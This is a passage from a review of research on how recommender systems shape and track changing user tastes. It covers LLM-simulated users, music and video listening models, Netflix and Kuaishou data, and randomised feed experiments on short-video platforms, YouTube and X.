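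*Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) instead gives each user simulated by a language model a permanent profile and a second one that changes as recommendations arrive. The changes then depend on the language model's predictions of how people develop, which may be wrong in ways that are hard to detect.

A simulated user's satisfaction can also reflect how active the user is described as being instead of how well the items suit them. *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences* (2026) tests two existing simulators with lists whose later pages contain only items that don't suit the user. Users described as highly active kept browsing these pages and reported higher satisfaction. A designer relying on these simulators could mistake a poor recommender for a good one.

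### Comparisons with real people

Several studies have compared users simulated by language models with real people, but most test whether a model can predict the next action or the outcome of a session. *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?* (2025) used 31,865 online shopping sessions averaging about seven actions each. Language models given only a prompt produced the customer's actual action 11.86% of the time. Further training on real click data raised this rate considerably.

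Other results are more favourable. *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025) paired customers of Amazon's shopping assistant with "digital twins", language models instructed to act like them. The twins approximated the customers' behaviour, with some important gaps. *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (2026) found that simulated users matched people more closely when given a realistic daily life as context. It also compared the simulated users' behaviour with the results of real tests of food recommendations. Such a simulator might correctly identify the better of two fixed recommenders but still mispredict how either would change someone's tastes over months.

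*LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (Horowitz and Plonsky, 2025) provides the clearest evidence on sequences. People and language models each chose 100 times between two options and saw the payoffs of both after every choice. In one task, the risky option usually paid 1 but occasionally lost 10. People and one version of Google's Gemini chose it at nearly the same average rate, 71% and 74%.

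The models and people reacted very differently to a loss. The models mostly avoided the risky option in the next round, but a round later the loss had almost no effect on their choices. People were least affected three rounds after a loss, and then became more wary again. Horowitz and Plonsky used small models from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently. The task was also about learning which option pays, so it can't show whether models reproduce human boredom. But it shows that a model can match human averages and still be wrong about how choices change over time, which is a serious problem if a recommender has to decide when to repeat something.

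Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation*, cover a much longer period, using three months of records from 200 users of the Chinese video platform Kuaishou. They asked 11 language models to predict what each person would do next. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 44.6, compared with 56.1 for human annotators on a sample of the tasks. The models predicted too many likes, purchases and other positive actions. They also made users too similar to one another. Real users' behaviour varied 0.29 times as much within one person's history as between people, while the ratio for simulated users was 0.7 to 0.87.

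The models received each person's real history before every prediction, so an early mistake could not affect later predictions. In a full simulation, a simulated user who likes too many videos would get different recommendations, and the errors could build up. Chen and colleagues leave such tests to future work.

They do report one measure of change, which is how much the set of topics a user engaged with differed from the previous day's, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). It averaged 0.63 for real users and 0.17 for synthetic users. However, the synthetic users came from a separate data set and were not copies of the real Kuaishou users. The measure also rises when a user's tastes stay fixed but the feed varies. Someone who likes ten topics equally and sees a random four each day would average 0.73 without any change in taste.

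None of these comparisons tests whether simulated users come to like something, or tire of it, at the same rate as people with the same exposures. Researchers could use the comics experiment to test this. They could give simulated readers, played by a language model, the same fifty comics in the CYCLE and REPEAT orders, describe some of the simulated readers as daily readers and others as occasional ones, and compare the gaps in their ratings with the human ones. Because the human data are public, the results may be in the model's training data, so a new experiment with unpublished material would be a safer test.

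## Changing tastes in music, film and news records

Records from streaming and news services show what real people played, watched and clicked, often over months. But nobody assigned those people their songs or films, so it is hard to tell whether an earlier choice changed a later one or both came from the same lasting taste.

### Habit or lasting difference

Suppose half the users of a music service are jazz fans, who play jazz each day with probability 0.8, and the other half play it with probability 0.2. One day's listening doesn't affect the next. Of the people who played jazz yesterday, 80% are fans, so their average chance of playing it today is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. For those who didn't play it, the chance is 0.32. Playing jazz therefore seems to double the chance of playing it the next day, but the difference comes entirely from the mix of fans and other users in each group.

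Economists call the causal effect of past choices on later ones state dependence, and lasting differences between people heterogeneity. As Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues note in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2026), research on separating the two goes back to the economist James Heckman's work in 1981. A week of jazz recommendations can create new jazz listeners only if there is state dependence; otherwise, people go back to their usual listening when the week ends.

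Lasting differences between listeners can also hide satiation. Suppose playing jazz makes everyone a quarter less likely to play it the next day, so the fans' chance drops from 0.8 to 0.6 and the others' from 0.2 to 0.15. The table shows the average chance of playing jazz today in each case, once listening has settled into its long-run pattern.

| Last two days | Past plays don't matter | A play lowers the next day's chance by a quarter |
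|---|---|---|
| Played yesterday | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Didn't play yesterday | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| Played, then didn't | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Didn't, then played | 0.50 | 0.43 |

In the right-hand column, people are still more likely to play jazz if they played it yesterday, even though they all tire of it. The satiation shows in the last two rows, which compare people who have one play each but in different orders, so the share of fans is the same in both. The chance of playing jazz is 0.43 in one row, a quarter below the 0.57 in the other.

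Later models of demand make a similar comparison. They give each person a lasting taste for each product and add a term for the product that person chose last. A positive term means habit, and a negative one means a wish for variety. If the model allows too little variation in people's lasting tastes, the remaining differences look like habit. The start of the record is another problem, because a person's first recorded choice depends on earlier choices that the researcher can't see.

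Moods are harder to deal with. Someone who plays jazz for a fortnight because of a new friend will have runs of jazz in their log, so the order of plays will seem to matter even if listening didn't change their taste. The best evidence comes from temporary discounts, random recommendations and other things that lead people to a choice for reasons unrelated to their taste. If those people later choose the product more often than others do, the first choice probably had an effect.

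### Boredom and return on Last.fm

Kapoor (2014), in *Models of Dynamic User Preferences and their Applications to Recommendation and Retention*, looked for boredom in a year of listening by 957 users of the music site Last.fm. She removed songs that came after a gap of less than five seconds, because they seemed to have started automatically. She recorded which artist each person played most on each day, and measured how readily people left an artist and how readily they came back.

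To account for lasting differences between listeners, Kapoor simulated a listening history for each person by drawing artists at random according to that person's average tastes. Real listeners were less likely than simulated ones to leave an artist, but they became more likely to leave the longer they stayed. After leaving, they returned at a higher rate than the simulated listeners at first, then at a lower one. Their return rate rose again after a longer absence but stayed below the simulated rate.

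The growing tendency to leave is the stronger evidence of boredom. People who quickly change artists drop out of the comparison first and the loyal ones remain, which by itself would make leaving less likely over time. The high early return rate could reflect habit, but also a passing mood or a new album.

Kapoor, Subbian and colleagues (2015) modelled these patterns for single songs in *Just in Time Recommendations*. Each song a person knows is in one of two hidden states: "sensitization", when they play it often, or "boredom", when they wait longer between plays. Each state has its own distribution of gaps between plays, and a further distribution sets how long the song stays in the state before switching to the other. The last gap in each record is incomplete because the person may play the song again after the data end. The model treats it as a gap of at least the observed length, since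 leaving it out would bias the estimates towards short gaps.

To rank songs, the model calculates how likely each one is to come up now, given that it hasn't yet. If s is the probability that the song is in the sensitised state and g is the time since its last play,

score = [s × f₁(g) + (1 − s) × f₂(g)] / [s × r₁(g) + (1 − s) × r₂(g)].

State 1 is sensitisation and state 2 is boredom. For each state, f(g) is the density of gaps of length g and r(g) is the share of gaps longer than g.

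For example, suppose s is 0.8, and a person plays a sensitised song in 50% of their sessions and a boring one in 5%. The chance of hearing the song in the next session starts at 41%. After five sessions without it, the song is probably in the boredom state and the chance is 11%. With constant rates, the chance can only fall while the song goes unplayed. In the fitted model, the return rate in the boredom state rises and then falls, so the chance can recover.

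Kapoor and colleagues fitted the model to three months of listening by 687 people and tested it on the fourth month. They measured time in sessions, which ended after a six-hour break. More than 90% of the songs had fewer than ten plays by the same person, too few to fit a separate model for each. The researchers therefore sorted all person-song pairs into 25 groups by how often the person played the song, and fitted one model per group.

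The typical error in the logarithm of the next gap was 0.98, compared with 1.19 for a model in which people return at a constant rate. If these are natural logarithms, the predictions were typically wrong by a factor of about 2.7, compared with 3.3 for the constant-rate model. A simpler two-state model, which ignores how long the song has been in its state, had an error of 1.07.

Some of this gain may come from lasting differences between pairs in the same group rather than from boredom. A few short gaps in a row can mean either that the person currently favours the song or that they always play it often. The simplest models can't use this information because they ignore a song's recent gaps.

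The researchers also used the scores to pick ten familiar songs for each session, and counted how many the person actually played.

| Method | Share of the ten songs that the person played | Share of the familiar songs played that were among the ten |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation with drifting tastes | 7.7% | 10.0% |
| Average number of plays | 10.8% | 12.3% |
| Plays weighted by recency | 13.3% | 18.4% |
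| Two-state model | 16.4% | 21.5% |

Matrix factorisation is at a disadvantage in this comparison because it is mainly a way of finding new items. The recency rule is a fairer baseline, and the two-state model's advantage over it came mostly from songs that people were returning to after a break. For those songs, the two-state model raised the share of correct recommendations from 2.2% to 5.1%, while for songs they currently favoured it raised the share only from 18.5% to 19.6%. About three-quarters of the familiar songs people played were ones they were returning to, so predicting when people will return to a song is a large part of the problem.

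Nobody received these recommendations, so the test can't show whether people would have enjoyed a song more at the recommended time. The model also has no state for songs that a person has given up for good, so it predicts that the person will eventually return to every song. An earlier plan, Kapoor's *Models for Dynamic User Preferences and Their Applications* (2013), included a "dropped" state.

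### New songs on Deezer

Last.fm listeners already knew the songs in Kapoor's model. Sguerra and colleagues studied how people get to know new ones on Deezer. They took 124 tracks from seven albums that came out on 19 November 2021, and kept only the listeners who met a track at least 40 times within two months, about 125,000 people. They counted a play of 30 seconds or more as listening and anything shorter as a skip. For x exposures, they fitted

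chance of listening = Φ(0.7952 + 0.0048x − 0.0002x²),

where Φ turns the number in brackets into a probability using the normal curve. The chance peaks at the twelfth exposure, but the rise is tiny. The formula gives 78.9% at the second exposure, 79.5% at the twelfth and 74.8% at the fortieth. Sguerra and colleagues note that it doesn't follow the data closely, so the real rise may be larger.

For 30 classic rock albums, which most listeners probably knew already, the chance of listening declined from the start. Two-process theories predict this, because more familiarity adds little when people already know the music. The same people appear at all 40 exposures, so a change in who was listening can't explain the curve for new songs. But the data exclude anyone who tired of a song after five plays, so the results describe fans, and most people probably get bored sooner.

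A second study, Sguerra, Tran and Hennequin's *Ex2Vec* (2023), grouped listeners to new tracks by their total number of exposures to a song. In the group with 5 to 16 exposures, listening declined from the start. In the three groups with more, up to 50, it rose and then fell, and the peak was higher in groups with more exposures. Someone who grows fond of a song will play it more and end up in a higher group, so the grouping itself may produce some of the difference between the curves.

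Ex2Vec represents each person and each song as a point in space. The distance between them stands for how unfamiliar the song is to that person, and each play reduces it for a while:

distance now = starting distance − λ × [sum over past plays of 1/√(time since the play + c)].

The distance can't go below zero, λ differs between people, and c stops very recent plays from counting too much. Interest is a quadratic function of the distance and is highest at some middle value. If the best distance is 5 and each play reduces the distance by about 1, a song that starts at 8 becomes more appealing for three plays and then less so, while one that starts at 4 only loses appeal.

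In Ex2Vec, repeating a song changes only the listener's distance to that song, so someone can come to like the Rolling Stones without liking the Beatles less. This avoids a problem with the mere-exposure equation of Curmei and colleagues, in which repeated exposure to sport lowers a person's liking for comedy. But it also means that hearing one song has no effect on interest in similar songs, an effect that recommenders often need to account for. Familiarity fades completely after a long enough break, so the model can't represent a lasting gain from exposure either.

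Sguerra and colleagues tested whether the model could predict listening and skipping for songs they had left out of each person's training data. Its balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates for listens and skips, was 64.3%. Guessing would give 50%, and assuming people do the same as last time gave 59.9%. The model also learned how often each person listens and how often each song gets a full hearing, which the simple rule doesn't use directly. Sguerra and colleagues did not test a version without the inverted U, so it is unclear how much of the 4.4-point gain comes from modelling exposure.

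*Uncertainty in Repeated Implicit Feedback as a Measure of Reliability* (Sguerra, Hennequin and colleagues, 2025), the third Deezer study, covers about 11 million interactions by 40,600 people. The chance of listening to a song peaked after around ten plays. In this study the group of listeners does change as plays add up, because people who dislike a song tend to stop playing it, so the rise could overstate how much liking grew. The later fall is harder to explain by people dropping out, since those who remain should be the ones who like the song most.

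People seldom skipped a song they had just played, and the chance of listening to it peaked again about 24 hours after the last play. A satiation score that fades smoothly, as in rebounding bandits, would not capture this daily pattern.

Sguerra and colleagues then gave more weight to plays at play counts and times when people rarely skip, and used the weights in matrix factorisation to find songs that each person hadn't heard. The share of test songs that appeared in the top ten rose from 2.39% to 2.47% on Deezer, and from 3.43% to 3.51% on Last.fm. Both gains are statistically significant but small. The test covered only songs that were new to the listener, so it doesn't show whether the method can predict when to repeat a song.

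### Recommendations and viewing history on Netflix

In all these music records, the service influenced what people heard. Zielnicki and colleagues tried to separate that influence from taste, using 35 days of viewing in early 2025 by about two million Netflix users in the United States, who could choose from some 7,000 titles. Netflix employed or paid all six authors. They treat each day as one choice, either a single title or nothing, and write the value of title j to a person as

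value = (taste today · features of j) + recommendation bonus + noise.

The bonus depends on the title and on whether it appears in the large banner, among the top 25 titles on the homepage or among the top 100. If v(j) is the value without the noise, the chance of choosing j is

exp(v(j)) / [1 + sum of exp(v(k)) over all titles k],

where the 1 stands for watching nothing. For a title that few people would otherwise choose, a bonus of 1.1 roughly triples the chance, because e^1.1 is about 3.

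A neural network estimates each person's current taste from everything they have watched, giving some titles more weight than others. Two people with the same history therefore get the same estimate. After someone watches a sports film, the model may predict that they will watch more sport, but the film might have made them like sport more or simply revealed that they already liked it. Zielnicki and colleagues say they care more about how preferences evolve than about separating these explanations. They report no estimate of how much watching one title changes later choices.

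The researchers need to separate the effect of a recommendation from the taste that prompted it. Netflix's recommender explores a little at random, and they assume that after adjusting for the information it had about the person and the title, the remaining differences in what it showed are as good as random. If the recommender uses a sign of interest that their model leaves out, such as a recent search, the estimated bonus will be too large.

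In a separate randomised experiment, Netflix made some kinds of title more prominent and others less so for five weeks, in eight groups of about a million users each. The researchers calculated diversion ratios, which measure the share of viewing lost by the less prominent titles that goes to another title. If the less prominent titles lose 100 viewings and another gains 10, the diversion to that title is 10%. The model's predictions correlated at 0.86 with the experimental results. This supports the model's account of how titles compete for viewers, but doesn't test its account of how tastes change.

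According to the model, viewing would fall by 4% if Netflix replaced its recommender with basic matrix factorisation, by 12% if it showed everyone the most popular titles, and by 16% if it recommended titles at random. The real losses might be larger, because viewers could lose trust in a worse recommender and give it less attention.

Zielnicki and colleagues also compared how often people watch a title recommended to them with how often an average person would watch it without a recommendation. They attribute 51.3% of the difference to selection: the people who got the recommendation were more likely to watch the title anyway. Another 6.8% is the effect a recommendation would have on anyone, and 41.9% comes from targeting people who respond to it more strongly. Crediting the recommender with the whole difference would overstate its effect by a factor of about two, because it would mistake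 lasting differences in taste for the effect of an earlier event, as with the jazz fans.

### Clicks outside the recommendation log

Netflix could record what was on its homepage, but in a service with many routes to the same item, a recommendation log may miss most of what people click. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* compares 17,512 clicks in a news app over six months with each reader's daily lists of recommended articles. On days when there was a list to compare, it contained 11.29% of the articles that readers clicked. Lists drawn from the other recommendations of the same day would have contained 9.13%.

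Readers also found articles through headlines, category tabs, search, notifications and other routes. Even the 11.29% doesn't measure clicks that the recommendations caused, because the log records that the app generated a list, but not whether the reader saw it or whether it came before the click.

Errors like these can hide satiation. Suppose seeing a political headline lowers a reader's chance of clicking on the next one from 10% to 8%. If half of readers see their recommendations, and half of all readers see a political headline somewhere else, then 75% of readers who were recommended a political headline have seen one, compared with 50% of the other readers. The two groups' click rates differ by only half a percentage point, a quarter of the true effect.

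A small number of clicks can also make it look as if tastes have narrowed. Readers' clicks covered a narrower range of subjects than their recommendations, partly because there were fewer clicks. Five articles can't cover as many subjects as a hundred can. When the study compared equal numbers of clicks and recommendations, the gap shrank, but it didn't disappear for readers with enough data.

### Random videos in a real feed

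Logs are more informative if the service sometimes picks items at random. Several public data sets include such items, but most lack information needed to study changing taste. One from Yahoo has ratings of ten random items from each of 5,400 people, but not the times of the ratings. The Open Bandit data set has 2.7 million random recommendations with times, but doesn't identify the users, so researchers can't follow a person from one item to the next.

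*KuaiRand* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2022) records how people responded to both random and ordinary recommendations on the video app Kuaishou. For about two weeks in 2022, Kuaishou occasionally replaced a recommended video with one drawn at random from a pool of 7,583, without telling users. The data include a code for each user, the time of every view and 12 kinds of response, such as likes and viewing time. They cover nearly 1.2 million random recommendations, along with 322 million ordinary ones made to the same 27,285 people over a month.

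When videos are shown at random, a researcher can compare what people do after a cookery video with what they do after a sports video, because their tastes didn't determine which one they got. But if someone watches the cookery video to the end, the recommender may show them more cookery. A later increase in cookery viewing could then come from a change in their tastes, a change in their feed, or both.

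The data are much less useful for studying repetition, because the random videos are far apart. Each person saw about 43 of them on average. If half of the ordinary recommendations fell in the period with random videos, about one video in 137 was random, and another random video followed within ten videos about 7% of the time. That gives about 84,000 close pairs. With 20 equally common genres, about 4,200 of those pairs would share a genre, or 210 per genre. Longer runs of random videos from one genre would be very rare.

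Gao and colleagues started with more than 200,000 people and kept only those who had met at least ten random videos. This favours heavy users, and if random videos put some people off the app, the data leave out many of those who reacted most. They also do not disclose the probability of a replacement, which is needed to reweight the full feed, though not to compare random videos with one another. Kuaishou could make a future data set more useful for studying satiation by inserting short random sequences instead of single videos and publishing the probabilities.

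## Randomised changes to live recommendation feeds

Kuaishou inserted its random videos one at a time into a feed that could change after every response. Several recent experiments instead randomised people into groups whose feeds differed for days or weeks. These experiments can show that a change to the feed altered what people did later, but not whether this happened because their tastes changed or because the system revised its estimate of those tastes.

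### Reminders to go to bed

In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) followed people for eight weeks after a change to their feeds ended. The experiment ran from 29 April to 6 May 2022 on one of China's largest short-video platforms. The average user there gets about 400 videos a day and watches about 120 of them for at least five seconds.

Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short clips telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. The platform randomly assigned 10% of its users to the campaign and left the rest with the usual ranking. When someone in the campaign used the app between 1 and 5 a.m., the system added a bonus to the clips' ranking scores until one had appeared in that person's feed. The campaign therefore boosted at most one video per person, out of roughly 3,200 over the eight days.

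Luo and colleagues analysed 100,000 people from each group. Reminders reached 18.5% of the campaign group and 2.3% of the control group. The campaign aimed to reduce late-night use, but night use was 14.8% higher in the campaign group than in the control group, and total use was 2.2% higher. The table shows a week-by-week comparison, which gives slightly lower figures for the campaign week. The 95% intervals in brackets come from the published standard errors.

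| Week | Total use | Night use |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign | +2.1% (1.2 to 2.9) | +13.8% (12.0 to 15.6) |
| First week after | +0.9% (0.0 to 1.7) | +6.9% (5.1 to 8.8) |
| Fourth week after | +0.9% (0.0 to 1.9) | +4.9% (3.2 to 6.7) |
| Eighth week after | +0.4% (−0.6 to 1.3) | +3.6% (1.8 to 5.4) |

The lasting rise in night use is clear, while the evidence for a lasting rise in total use is weak.

These figures average over everyone in the campaign group, most of whom never saw a reminder. Luo and colleagues estimate that night use rose 93% among people who saw one because of the campaign. That percentage is too high, because it divides the extra viewing of people who were already on the app at night by the average night use of all users, a third of whom never opened the app at night that week.

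### More games than celebrities

The feed changed well beyond the reminders. The table compares the campaign group with the control group for some of the 38 categories.

| Category | Share of control group's feed | Change in feed share, campaign week | Change in feed share, next eight weeks | Change in share of viewing, campaign week | Change in share of viewing, next eight weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
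| Games | 3.92% | +3.9% | +3.9% | +4.3% | +4.3% |
| Anime | 3.19% | +2.2% | +2.5% | +2.3% | +2.5% |
| Celebrities | 2.03% | +1.5% | +0.6% | +1.6% | +1.0% |
| Current affairs | 0.61% | −1.8% | −1.3% | −2.1% | −1.2% |
| Books | 1.26% | −2.4% | −2.4% | −1.9% | −2.4% |

The changes are percentages of small shares. After the campaign, the average person in the campaign group got one extra celebrity video every five or six days, but more than one extra games video every day. If all the extra games videos in the campaign week went to the 16% who saw a reminder because of the campaign, each of them got nearly eight more a day, which is a surprising result of one clip about sleep.

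The shifts towards games and away from books stayed the same size after the campaign, while the effect on night use fell by half or more. A constant shift could mean that the groups' feeds already differed before the campaign. The published checks compare the groups' earlier demographics and usage, but not the mix of videos they received. But with 100,000 people in each group, chance alone would rarely produce a gap as large as the one for games.

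Luo and colleagues also divided people into fifths by how much celebrity content their feeds had contained in the week before. They expected the largest effects in the middle, where the system had some evidence of interest but its estimate was still uncertain.

| Earlier exposure to celebrity videos | Change in their share of the feed |
|---|---|
| Highest fifth | −0.05% |
| Second fifth | +1.13% |
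| Third fifth | +1.71% |
| Fourth fifth | +0.62% |
| Lowest fifth | +0.62% |

The pattern is consistent with the effect depending on earlier exposure, but the data don't establish this. Even the largest effects amount to one extra celebrity video every nine days, and none of the differences from the highest fifth is statistically significant.

The effects within the fifths also raise some doubt about the main result. They average about 0.013 percentage points, less than half the 0.030 for the whole sample in the same week. Comparing people with similar earlier feeds removes much of the effect, so the campaign group may have had slightly more celebrity content from the start. The two analyses may not cover exactly the same people and days, which could also explain some of the difference.

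### Did the viewers change, or the system?

Luo and colleagues think the system had underestimated some people's interest in celebrities. It rarely showed them celebrity videos, so it collected little evidence that could correct the mistake until the campaign supplied some. In their model, a person's true liking θ is fixed. The system starts with an estimate m and revises it:

new estimate = (1 − w) × m + w × θ,

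where w is larger when the evidence is more informative. Because updates are costly, the system changes its recommendations only if the estimate moves by more than some threshold. Suppose θ is 0.9, m is 0.5 and the threshold is 0.1. If ordinary viewing gives a w of 0.2, the estimate moves by 0.08 and the feed stays the same. If the campaign raises w to 0.5, the estimate moves by 0.2 and the person gets more celebrity videos from then on. The model shows how a brief campaign could have a lasting effect without changing anyone's taste. It can't show that taste stayed the same, because it assumes so.

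To look for a change in the viewers, the researchers split viewing into two factors:

videos watched = videos recommended × share of recommended videos watched.

If the reminders had worked like advertisements for celebrities, people should have become more willing to watch celebrity videos and related ones. The share watched rose in almost every category, but not significantly more in those that celebrity fans tended to see. The effect on recommendations was larger in those categories. The slope relating the effect to a category's closeness to celebrity content was 797 for recommendations (p < 0.001) and 153 for the share watched (p = 0.23), a difference of about 2.7 standard errors if the two estimates are independent. Luo and colleagues conclude that the system had revised its estimates, and that people watched a larger share because the system also chose better videos within each category.

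This makes an advertising effect less likely, but the share watched is a poor measure of taste. Suppose someone gets eight celebrity videos a day and watches two. They then come to like celebrities more and watch three of the eight. The system responds by adding four weaker celebrity videos, which they skip. They now watch three of twelve, which is still a quarter, even though their taste has changed. A change in recommendations doesn't rule out a change in taste either, since a good recommender should respond when tastes change.

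A habit of staying up late could explain much of the result. If about an eighth of all viewing takes place between 1 and 5 a.m., the night hours account for the entire rise in total use in the week after the campaign. A better-matched feed should have increased daytime viewing too. Luo and colleagues argue that habit would repeat old viewing patterns instead of reshaping the feed across 38 categories. But if late-night feeds usually contain more games and anime, extra late-night viewing would shift the daily category totals by itself. Comparing only the daytime feeds of the two groups would test whether late-night viewing explains the shift.

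The researchers also checked viewing of live streams, which the boosted ranking doesn't select. It didn't rise, which they take as evidence that people had not simply grown fonder of the platform. But the estimate for the week after the campaign has a margin of error of about 2.5% either way, so it can't rule out a rise as small as the 0.9% in total use.

### The same predictions in a different order

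Viewing can also change when both taste and the system's estimate of it stay the same. *Toward Better Interactions in Recommender Systems* (Zhao, Adomavicius and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment with 987 volunteers on MovieLens. The same algorithm predicted everyone's ratings, and the experiment varied only how the site arranged each person's top 240 films over ten pages.

The normal list puts the 24 films with the highest predicted ratings on the first page, the next 24 on the second, and so on. "Serpentining" spreads the best films across the first four pages. The first page has the films ranked 1, 5, 9 and so on up to 93, and the second has those ranked 2, 6, 10 and so on up to 94. The average rank on the first page worsens from 12.5 to 47, but on the fourth page it improves from 84.5 to 50. "Cycling" moves a film down the list after the person has seen it listed three times. One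 version reorders the list between visits, and the other reorders it whenever the person returns to the home page.

| Arrangement | People | Clicks and wishlist additions in half a month | Left the experimental recommender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 148 | 3.7 | 9% |
| Serpentining | 145 | 6.0 | 12% |
| Cycling between visits | 134 | 5.8 | 15% |
| Cycling within visits | 129 | 6.1 | 22% |
| Serpentining and cycling between visits | 128 | 4.4 | 13% |
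| Serpentining and cycling within visits | 118 | 4.4 | 9% |

Serpentining was associated with 62% more clicks and wishlist additions than the normal list. This increase could happen without any change in taste, because people who go on to later pages still find good films there. A designer who treated clicks as a measure of liking could mistake the effect of the new layout for a growing interest in films.

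The size of these effects is uncertain. The p-values for the three single changes lie between 0.03 and 0.06, and Zhao and colleagues compared many outcomes. More activity also didn't mean that people thought the recommendations were better. In a survey that about a tenth of the participants answered, those given serpentining found the recommendations less useful, and those given either kind of cycling found them less accurate.

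### Slanted menus on a copy of YouTube

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a site that looked like YouTube for *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. It used real YouTube videos and recommendations but didn't personalise them from anyone's viewing history, which avoids the problem of a system that revises its estimate of each person.

In three experiments, people watched a first video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose up to four more from menus of four. Slanted menus had three videos that took the same side as the video just watched and one that took the other side, while balanced menus had two from each side. People had to watch at least 30 seconds of each video, and sessions averaged 23 minutes. The researchers measured people's opinions roughly a week before the session and immediately afterwards, and analysed 1,650,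 1,679 and 2,715 people respectively.

The slanted menus changed what people watched, but mostly by no more than would be expected if people picked from them at random. With random picking, the chance of choosing a video on the first video's side is 75% at the first choice, 62.5% at the second, and about 56% and 53% at the third and fourth. The average is about 62%, which is 12 percentage points higher than with balanced menus. Slanted menus shifted conservatives' choices by 12 points and liberals' by 6, so a change in taste isn't needed to explain either shift.

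The researchers measured opinions on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). Most effects of the slanted menus were too small to distinguish from zero, although the experiments could reliably detect effects of 0.02 to 0.04. The two exceptions came from the third experiment, on the minimum wage, where slanted menus moved conservatives by 0.03 and moderates who had started with a conservative video by 0.05. Among conservatives in the gun-control experiment, the 95% interval for the effect had an upper limit of 0.04, equivalent to 16% of them moving one step on every five-point question.

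A fourth experiment, with 1,032 people, used fixed sequences of videos that either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme. The increase in extremity had no detectable effect on opinions, though moderates moved somewhat towards the side they had watched.

These results put an upper limit on how much a short session changes political opinions, but opinions are different from tastes in content. Someone can enjoy a well-made video against gun control and still support gun control, or agree with every video about the minimum wage and be tired of the subject. Viewing time sometimes changed much more than opinions did. In the third experiment, among moderates who started with a liberal video, those shown slanted menus spent 7.3 minutes longer on the site than those shown balanced menus, with no detectable change in opinion.

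One comparison, among moderates with balanced menus, comes closer to measuring taste. The experiment randomly assigned them a liberal or a conservative first video, then let them choose each later video from two liberal and two conservative ones. Starting with a conservative video did not change how likely they were to pick liberal videos later. A large change in their taste for either side should have shown up in these choices. But the initial exposure was a single video, so, as with the comics session, we can infer little from it about months of viewing.

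### Accounts people keep following

On a real platform, earlier exposure can also have lasting effects through the accounts a person follows. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned American users of X to its algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. The chronological feed shows posts from followed accounts, newest first, without estimating the user's taste. The main sample was the 4,965 people who completed the final survey.

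Switching people from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved their views on policy and current events by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching the algorithm off for people who already used it had no detectable effect, and an earlier study of Facebook and Instagram also found no detectable change in political attitudes when the algorithm was off.

The difference between switching on and off is unlikely to be due to chance. If the two switches had equal and opposite effects, the estimates, 0.124 and 0.017, should add up to about zero, but their sum is nearly three standard errors above zero. However, the two groups had chosen different feeds before the experiment, and they may also differ in how easily a feed influences them.

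Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the accounts people follow explain part of the result. People who switched to the algorithm became more likely to follow conservative activists. The researchers also recorded what some participants would see in the chronological feed. In that feed, posts from conservative accounts were 9 percentage points more common for people who had switched to the algorithm than for those who had stayed on the chronological feed. Resetting a platform's estimate of a user's tastes would not remove this difference.

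The final survey took place before participants were free to leave their assigned feeds, so it can't show how long the change in opinions would last after someone switched back.

### Freezing the estimate and testing everyone on the same videos

An experiment could separate a change in taste from a change in the system by randomising both the exposure and the system's learning. On a video platform, it might work like this:

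1. Everyone rates the same 20 videos in a random order, including ten about cookery. The platform saves its estimate of each person's taste and the list of accounts they follow.
2. For two weeks, half of the people get extra cookery videos, and the other half get the same number of extra videos from a mix of genres. The platform picks these at random within each genre. It records all responses but keeps its estimates frozen, so the rest of the feed doesn't adapt.
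3. The extra videos stop. For a random half of each group, the platform updates its estimates using the recorded responses. For the others, the estimates stay frozen.
4. Everyone rates 20 new videos, again including ten about cookery, and repeats this with fresh videos a week and a month later.

The explanations then predict different gaps between the cookery group and the mixed group.

| What the extra cookery changed | Ratings of the common videos | Cookery viewing with frozen estimates | Cookery viewing with updated estimates |
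|---|---|---|---|
| The person's taste | Differ | Differs | Differs |
| Only the system's estimate | Same | Same | Differs |
| Only the accounts people follow | Same | Differs | Differs |

The platform could test the third explanation by restoring the saved list of accounts for some people. The later ratings, and asking people before each video how much they expect to like it, would help distinguish a lasting change in taste from satiation and from the preference discovery that Della Lena and colleagues describe.

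Platforms can override their own estimates of users' tastes. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) replaced each treated person's taste vector with one drawn at random from the control group. This breaks the link between a person's taste and their feed, but it also changes what they see. Freezing each person's own vector instead keeps the rest of the feed closer to normal. The platform would also need to freeze the parts of the system that learn from all users, or one group's responses could affect another group's feed. Luo and colleagues note that such spillovers may have made their estimates too small.

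A sample of about 2,000 people would be enough, which is 1% of the number that Luo and colleagues analysed. With about 1,000 in each exposure group, there would be an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 0.1 points in the change in cookery ratings. This assumes that ratings on a nine-point scale are as noisy as they seemed to be in the comics experiment, and that the true change in liking varies between people with a standard deviation of 0.5.

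Repeated surveys alongside a live feed are also practical. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) combined them with records of platform behaviour to test five ways of altering social media feeds. But surveys can change what people do. On MovieLens, people who got the survey early rated an average of 12.2 films in half a month, compared with 7.5 among those who got it at least a month after joining. Some people in each group should therefore do only the last rating task, so that researchers can check whether the earlier tasks affected the results.

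## What an algorithm should aim for when it changes tastes

Even if a platform ran that experiment and learned exactly how each person's taste responds to what they watch, it would still have to decide what to do with the knowledge. If tastes only wear out and recover, as in rebounding bandits, few people would object to maximizing ratings. But if the changes last, the platform may get the highest ratings by making people easier to please.

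Imagine someone who always rates comedies 7 out of 9. They rate their first conspiracy video 3, but each one they watch raises their rating of the next by a point, up to 9. Twenty comedies would earn 140 points and twenty conspiracy videos 159. An algorithm that has these numbers and maximises total ratings will choose the conspiracy videos, and better data would not change its choice.

### Whose taste should count

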